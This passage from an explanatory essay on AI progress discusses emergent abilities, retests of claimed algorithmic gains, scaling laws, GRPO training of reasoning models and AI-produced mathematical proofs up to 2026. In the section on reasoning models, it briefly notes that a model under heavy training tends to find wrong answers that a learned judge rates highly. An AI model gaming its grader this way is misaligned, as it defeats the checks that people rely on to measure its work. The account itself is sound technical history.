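Marcus and Davis's point about reliability is much stronger, and it weakens the comparison with ENIAC. ENIAC was general in the sense that a machine of its kind can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Its faults only made it slow and limited the size of the problems it could handle. A model that often gets five-digit multiplication wrong has a more serious fault than slowness. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig showed that the 2023 models would attempt almost any task in words, and that this was new. Whether that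 is enough to count as AGI depends on the definition. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) describes AGI as at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and the 2023 models did not meet that standard. Later models overcame many of the failures on Marcus and Davis's list, which led to new declarations that AGI had arrived.

Another objection would apply even if language models made no mistakes. Kilov (2026) reports in *Emergence is Overrated* that David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less". A physicist can use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound, whereas a language model may be a vast collection of separate calculators. By this standard, doing tasks well, however many, would not be enough to make a system intelligent.

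Kilov replied that most human expertise would fail this test too. In one experiment, people read about a general who split up his army to converge on a fortress along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it when nobody told them that the story was relevant. Chess masters likewise lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. This is a good answer to the claim that language models are not general because their knowledge is piecemeal. It does not show that their knowledge is piecemeal in the same way as an expert's, and people still learn from far less text than the models do.

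### Whether scale alone can produce a new ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, so extending the earlier trend would not have predicted the rise. On MMLU, for instance, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² FLOP or less, but did clearly better when trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

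Their best evidence for scale came from the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had scored 49.4 percent. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 did poorly because it reads only from left to right, and they suggested training a model that could use the context on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change. It had 540 billion weights and used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

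Some methods also work only at scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step did not beat asking for the answer directly until models were trained with about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning on written instructions made one type of model worse at 8 billion weights and better at 68 billion, although another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. A researcher who had tried either method on a small model could reasonably have rejected it. So the value of a building block can depend on scale, as it did for rectified units in AlexNet.

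Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, a model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance of a completely correct answer is then p⁵:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Completely correct answers |
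|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 1.50 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but if only completely correct answers count, the model seems unable to add for a long time and then improves quickly. A small test exaggerates this pattern, since a model that is right once in a thousand times will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

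Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on multiplication and addition with models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only for ranking the correct option first. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by using a strict enough scoring rule.

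This explains many of the jumps, but not all. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six such tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this when the scores would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models improved abruptly on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam once their training loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes one of the measures Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps. By that measure, scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four models of increasing size would not count as a jump.

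Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation from either side's in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, successes and failures. The share of successes rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size, as is usual for large models because of the cost, may see a sudden jump in performance when a success happens to follow a failure at a smaller size.

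The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so the scoring rule had not created them. They also found a minimum size below which every model failed. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar threshold in a retrieval task, which transformers with too few layers cannot solve. Zhao and colleagues also retrained parts of a model with 500 million weights from 80 random starting points. On MMLU, some versions scored near zero and others at least 25 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so much of this split was between versions that had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and versions that had not.

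*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects such jumps to the attention patterns a model learns. In ten training runs at each of five model sizes, abilities appeared suddenly, and at unpredictable times, when the model learned the patterns a task needs. The largest model had 410 million weights and GPT-3 had over 400 times as many, so the same may not hold for leading models. A survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as disputed.

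An ability can be new even if it develops gradually. A program becomes useful for accounts only when it gets all five digits of a number right rather than four, even if its accuracy improved smoothly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted Schaeffer and colleagues' finding but still held that the models were general, and their main argument does not require a sudden jump in ability.

The eight versions of GPT-3 are the clearest evidence that a model's size affects what it can do. Brown and colleagues trained all of them on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources, with nearly the same design, and only the largest could usually add three-digit numbers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to perform tasks from few or no examples, but comparing it with GPT-3 gives weaker evidence about size because GPT-3 also had far more training text.

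Such abilities may still not be new in kind. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. This applies the recombination claim to what a model can do instead of how engineers built it. The claim may be right about many of the tests, but in-context learning would still need explaining, since nobody designed a part of GPT-3 to provide it. The best-supported answer is that scale can produce a new ability when the design is suitable and the training text contains what the task requires.

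### What had changed by late 2026

Developers of leading language models still begin much as OpenAI did in 2020, by training a network with attention layers to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Most of the changes come after this initial training. Developers now train the models further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length before responding, and connect them to other software. Many models also accept images.

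The networks have changed too, though companies often keep the details secret. Kaliaperumal describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 with its weights open to the public. It has 2.8 trillion weights and can work with a million tokens at once, compared with GPT-3's 2,048. Like many recent models, it is a mixture of experts, an idea that dates from 1991, and uses only some of its weights for each token. Moonshot credits changes to the architecture with a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. One is Kimi Delta Attention, which an earlier Moonshot model used in three of every four attention layers. Much like the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced, it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones.

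## Retests of how much new methods contributed

Researchers who propose a new method nearly always report that it beats the alternatives, as Moonshot did when it claimed a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. Several groups have repeated such comparisons under more equal conditions, and most of the gains they checked shrank or disappeared. These retests matter because, if all the reported gains were real and added up, recent machine learning would owe much of its progress to invention.

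### Improvements that did not hold up

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller and faster, usually with some further training to recover lost accuracy. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, collected results from 81 papers. They found that pruning works, and that removing the weights closest to zero can shrink a network substantially with little or no loss of accuracy. But they could not tell whether pruning methods had improved. About a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and even the most common pairing of dataset and design appeared in only 22 papers. One influential method from 2015 had already appeared in 1989.

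JPT's news summary *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* reported "no clear evidence of performance improvements over a 10-year period". That is accurate, but researchers had measured the methods too inconsistently for anyone to know whether they had improved. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, later found that several pruning papers had also used badly chosen training settings, which distorted the comparisons further.

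*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) provides more direct evidence from recommender systems, which predict what a customer will want to buy or watch. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and reproduced the results of seven. Simple methods, such as recommending whatever people with similar histories had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. In one test, the programs had to guess a product that the researchers had hidden from each user's record. A neural method included it in its top five suggestions 42 percent of the time. Suggesting the most popular products to everybody succeeded 54 percent of the time, but the paper that introduced the neural method had not tried that.

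A follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. Careless handling of the neural methods is unlikely to explain the earlier result, because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran them with the settings their inventors had reported as best.

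Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested proposed changes to the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt dozens of modifications in one codebase and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million weights. Most did not help. Those that did were mainly small changes, such as a different function inside each unit, or changes that made the model slower or gave it more weights. Several other helpful ones came from the codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests that some improvements depend on details of the software. The team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new versions, and the six who replied all confirmed that the versions were correct.

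Five years later Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer proposals. They trained 19 modified transformers and an unmodified one, each with 1.2 billion weights, and scored them on 12 tests. Only two modifications improved the score by more than chance could easily explain. The better of the two raised the average from 48.3 to 49.2 percent. All three attempts to train the other with 3 billion weights failed. Five modifications made the model clearly worse, including one proposed by Moonshot's Kimi team, which lowered the score by 6 percentage points.

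### Weak baselines, uneven tuning and luck

A baseline is the existing method that researchers compare a new one with. Its results depend on hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which is the step size in gradient descent. Researchers have more reason to adjust these settings carefully for their own method than for the baseline. A weak method that wins such a comparison may become the baseline for the next paper.

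Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much a baseline's settings can affect the apparent advantage of a new optimizer. Optimizers are procedures for adjusting a network's weights, and AdamW, which Karpathy added to the 1989 digit reader, has long been the standard one. Papers have claimed that many newer optimizers train language models twice as fast, but several of those papers used an AdamW baseline with settings from GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate of that baseline, a model with about 100 million weights trained up to twice as fast. No new optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion weights the best was about 1.1 times as fast.

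Luck can also produce an apparent improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained their unmodified transformer three times, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples each time, its average score varied from 48.15 to 48.53 percent. A researcher who trains each version once could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress. Testing many modifications makes this mistake more likely. Six of the 19 modifications looked significantly better than the baseline when Zhao and colleagues judged each on its own, but only two did after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

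Testing methods with shared settings may favour the standard design, since Wen and colleagues found that even similar optimizers can need very different settings. Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the hyperparameters the same for nearly every version, and Zhao and colleagues did no tuning for individual methods. The two transformer studies therefore show that few modifications help when simply added to an existing system, but not how well each could do after a year of adjustment like the one Krizhevsky gave AlexNet.

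### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers need a common unit to add up the improvements that survive retesting. They usually use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method reaches a certain loss with 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and a new one reaches it with 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 4.

Estimating such gains for large models usually requires a scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models and concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. Under their rule, with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally,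 by roughly 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 laws to small test models, weights left out of the count of model size, and an unsuitable training schedule.

DeepMind's formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model that the company trained to test it:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the losses from having too few weights and too little text.

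GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens of training text per weight, whereas DeepMind's rule of thumb is about 20. Putting GPT-3's numbers into the formula, and comparing them with a smaller model that follows the rule, gives this result:

| | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited weights | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss | Training compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.15 × 10²³ |
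| Balanced model | 32 billion | 640 billion | 0.11 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.23 × 10²³ |

The two models should reach the same loss, so the compute-equivalent gain from better balance is 3.15 / 1.23, or about 2.6. The balanced model needs no new components or extra compute.

### An estimate from the historical record

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the total gain from all improvements. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each weight and each token counts for more the later a model appeared. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

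Over about a decade, that rate gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while training compute grew about a million-fold. To divide the credit, Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors. This avoids the problem of order in Karpathy's replication. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. Between a 2016 recurrent network and GPT-3, for instance, scaling accounted for about 89 percent of the improvement.

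They also estimated the gain from the transformer alone at about 7-fold, though anything from 3-fold to 46-fold was compatible with the data.

Ho and colleagues warned that the figure of 22,000 was an extrapolation. Their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000. Newer models also tended to have both better methods and more compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate statistically. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later acknowledged an argument that the true rate of improvement might be as much as nine times slower than his paper had estimated.

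Other estimates mostly fall in the same broad range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while the compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, but the lowest covers only small models and the highest includes improvements made after the initial training. Such figures can agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one of three nearly identical estimates concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

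Many of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption explicitly, because there was not enough data to test it.

### Rebuilding the gains one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with a modern transformer with only 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tried several learning rates for each version.

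| Modern choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---:|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step in a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The encoding in the 2017 transformer | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
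| Current schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes halved the compute. Their combined effect was also smaller than the separate figures suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues simultaneously reversed four of the changes made since 2017, they measured a difference of a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the individual gains predicted 3.55. For the whole step from an older network to the modern transformer, they measured 7.9, while multiplication predicted 21.7. Using the results of individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the two measurements to 2.7 and 5.9, which are still below the predictions.

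They suggest this is because parts of a system come to depend on one another. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much engines alone had improved. For the same reason, the effects measured in AlexNet's ablations can't simply be added together.

Gundlach and colleagues then used other researchers' figures to account for improvements they had not tested. They credited mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of about 2, better data with about 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens with about 1.6. The total was still only 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

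### An advantage that grows with compute

The older network in this comparison was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997 that learns what to keep in its running summary and what to discard. LSTMs were a leading design for language models before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute, C:

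Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove from this text. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Every tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the gain.

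At a loss of 5.3 the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at a loss of 4.4 it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the curves to the compute typical of notable 2017 models gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, the modern transformer and one with 2017-style components had almost the same exponent, so the smaller changes saved a similar proportion of compute at every size tested.

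The change from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also matters more at large scale. The two rules give similar results near the sizes that Kaplan studied and diverge above them. Gundlach and colleagues extended all their estimates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the trend among notable models in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
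| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain on that scale. That gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but the gap is far narrower than it was for small models.

If this is right, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all of the same design, efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs of equal performance, but would stay at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers. The series involves no new inventions, so the apparent progress comes from spending more on a design that makes better use of the money. Forethought's *Notes on Implications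 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such effects as weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

### How far the result can be trusted

The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's number. Gundlach and colleagues trained it on 40 tokens per weight, which takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Their estimate for 2023 extrapolates to more than 60,000 times as much compute, so small errors in an exponent could change the result greatly. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated a gain above 20,000, though for about 10²³ FLOP. The same two changes supplied most of the gain in all these variations, so the ranking of the changes is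 more reliable than the estimated size of the total gain.

The LSTM might also be a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate as carefully as the transformer's and found that one layer worked better than two. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings may exist. However, the test used passages of only 128 tokens, which was unfavourable to the transformer because transformers tend to have a greater advantage on long texts.

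Another problem with measuring progress by loss is that networks with nearly equal loss may differ greatly in what they can do. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a simpler function, the loss rose by just 2.4 percent, but the average test score fell by 16 percentage points.

The largest gap in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments is data, because they trained every network on the same web text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study from September 2026, Patel and Han combined transformer designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They compared the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The newer datasets were larger and more carefully filtered. For one of them, a trained program selected text likely to improve a model's performance.

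This is much more than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for data, but it does not contradict their main result. Patel and Han compared only transformers, so their figure for better models leaves out the change from LSTMs to transformers. Multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, which overstates the combined gain. They measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

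Patel and Han expected careful filtering to matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. They also thought compute-equivalent gain undervalues work on model design, much of which aims to keep large training runs from failing. Tests on small networks, including Karpathy's with a tiny digit reader, cannot measure that benefit.

### Compute at the frontier and technique below it

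Companies keep many of their methods secret, so experiments with public techniques might miss the most valuable ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for evidence of these methods in the results of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, into the effects of training compute, release date and developer, plus a remainder for each model.

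Compute explained most of the performance of the best models. It accounted for 77 percent of the result for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the leader in the first year of the data, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the leader in the last period. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two models, while improvements shared across the whole field contributed a factor of 7.5 over the same time.

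Technique mattered more for small models. Nvidia and Microsoft, the most efficient developers, used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Among major developers, the compute needed to score about 15 percent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues attributed about equal shares of that drop to secret methods and shared progress.

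The small model at the end of the comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, was made by pruning a model with 15 billion weights and retraining what was left. Its compute figure apparently leaves out the training of the larger model, which would exaggerate the saving. The figures for several leading models, including GPT-4.5, are outside estimates, but excluding them did not change the overall pattern. Mertens and colleagues also excluded models that reason at length before answering, so their results do not cover much of the progress since 2024.

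Nearly all the models in the study were transformers, so the results show what separates one transformer from another, and any benefit they all get from the design counts as an effect of compute. The finding that compute drives the frontier therefore doesn't mean that older methods would have done as well with the same compute.

### New parts and old ones after the retests

On the whole, the retests support the claim that recent machine learning mostly recombines older methods and adds few new parts. Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer since 2017, and most of those that anyone has retested added little. The same is true of new optimizers. The small improvements that were real usually saved less than half the compute.

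The claim is weaker when it credits progress to old methods with more computing power. The LSTM was twenty years old when the transformer appeared, so it is a good test of what an older building block could have done with modern hardware. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would only have matched an early transformer trained with about 4 × 10¹⁹. Many of the transformer's parts were old, but arranging them without recurrence was a recent invention, and it contributed far more than all the later adjustments that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

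The transformer would have been worth much less without the growth in compute. With the compute budgets of 2012, it might have looked like another modest improvement. Progress cannot be divided into fixed shares for invention and scale, because each made the other more valuable. The Chinchilla rule does not fit the recombination claim well either. It improved language models without a new part or a larger compute budget, by correcting a mistake about how much text a model of a given size needs.

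## Reasoning models and the mathematical proofs of 2026

The retests mostly measured the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next word. Much of the progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 has come from a later stage, which produces reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of working before answering. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. Two years later, such models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

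### How a language model learns to reason

OpenAI kept its training method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a language model of 671 billion weights that had so far learned only to continue text. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. A simple program marked the answer by comparing it with the correct one, or by running the model's code on test cases. The program also rewarded the right layout, but it did not mark the reasoning, so the model could reach the answer in any way that worked.

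Reinforcement learning then made the successful attempts more likely. In DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is an attempt's reward and A is its "advantage". Suppose the model tries a problem four times and only the second answer is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

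| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training adjusts the weights to increase the group's average value of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

The ratio ρ is an attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the first part of the formula for the correct attempt starts at 1.73 and rises until the attempt is 20 percent more likely. It then stays at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so one lucky answer can't change the weights too much. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

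A rare success counts for more than a common one. A correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one in 16 attempts, and 1 if half the attempts succeed. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In each of 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. It then correctly answered 77.9 percent of the questions on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high school students, up from 15.6 percent before training. Taking its most frequent answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers, checked its own work more often and tried alternative approaches.

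R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the public version, R1, DeepSeek went back to the original language model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples. At that stage the model scored 59.0 percent on the AIME, well below R1-Zero, and further rounds of training brought it to 79.8 percent. Later models have long since passed these scores.

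Nobody programmed the model to check its work, but its original training text included examples of people checking theirs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. Reinforcement learning could therefore select behavior that the model already had in some form.

### The age of the parts

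GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, is closely related to the 1992 policy gradient method that adjusted AlphaGo's policy network, but it uses the advantage instead of the result of the game. The usual version for language models, from 2017, needed a second large network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

Written-out reasoning became a standard technique in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues showed that examples with worked steps improved a model's answers. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had trained a network to check solutions to school mathematics problems automatically. DeepSeek preferred fixed rules for such problems, because a model under heavy training tends to find wrong answers that a judging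 network rates highly.

So reasoning models had few new parts. They also needed a language model that could already solve some of the problems, since GRPO has nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds.

### Whether the training creates abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

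| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it no longer solves problem B at all. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models solved more problems on one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more than its trained version within 128 attempts.

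Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had occasionally answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In the programming tests, guessing was hardly possible because a program had to pass every test case. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat the original at every k, so other kinds of training can add abilities.

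The GRPO formula suggests a reason. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6 percent of the time, so the training seldom has a success to reinforce. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

Later work found conditions under which reinforcement learning does give a model new abilities. *ProRL* (2025), by Nvidia researchers, reports that a small model trained for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks solved some puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt, although there was often no such gain in mathematics. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments with artificial problems that reinforcement learning added abilities when earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were slightly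 too hard for the model to solve reliably. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a model can go beyond its starting point if its training follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones.

The finding by Yue and colleagues therefore seems right about the training they tested but too pessimistic as a general rule. Reliability is also harder to separate from ability when a task is long. Suppose that a proof takes 500 steps, errors are independent, and the model cannot go back to correct a mistake. A model that is 90 percent reliable per step would succeed about once in 10²³ attempts, while one that is 99 percent reliable would succeed about once in 150. The more reliable model does nothing new at any single step, but only it can produce the proof in practice. Yue and colleagues note that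 with astronomically many attempts, even random typing would produce the right answer.

### From AlphaProof to general models

DeepMind took a more specialised route with AlphaProof. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and searched for the next step much as AlphaZero searched for a move. DeepMind trained it on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. People translated the Olympiad problems by hand, and the system needed up to three days for some of them, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six.

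A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand open questions. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

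The amount of computation behind later results varied widely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, or copies of a model working on parts of the task, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". In October the company published 372 results from an unreleased model. Almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

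AlphaProof could only prove theorems in Lean. The broader models took over its field without its specialised design, as GPT-3 had begun to take over separate language tasks. However, mathematics suits these models unusually well because a computer can check success exactly, as it can in Go. Guo and colleagues named a reliable checker as one of the main requirements for their method.

### The local smoothing conjecture

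The American mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. It holds that waves can focus strongly only for a brief time. For example, a circular ripple travelling inwards piles up into a high peak at the centre, but only for an instant.

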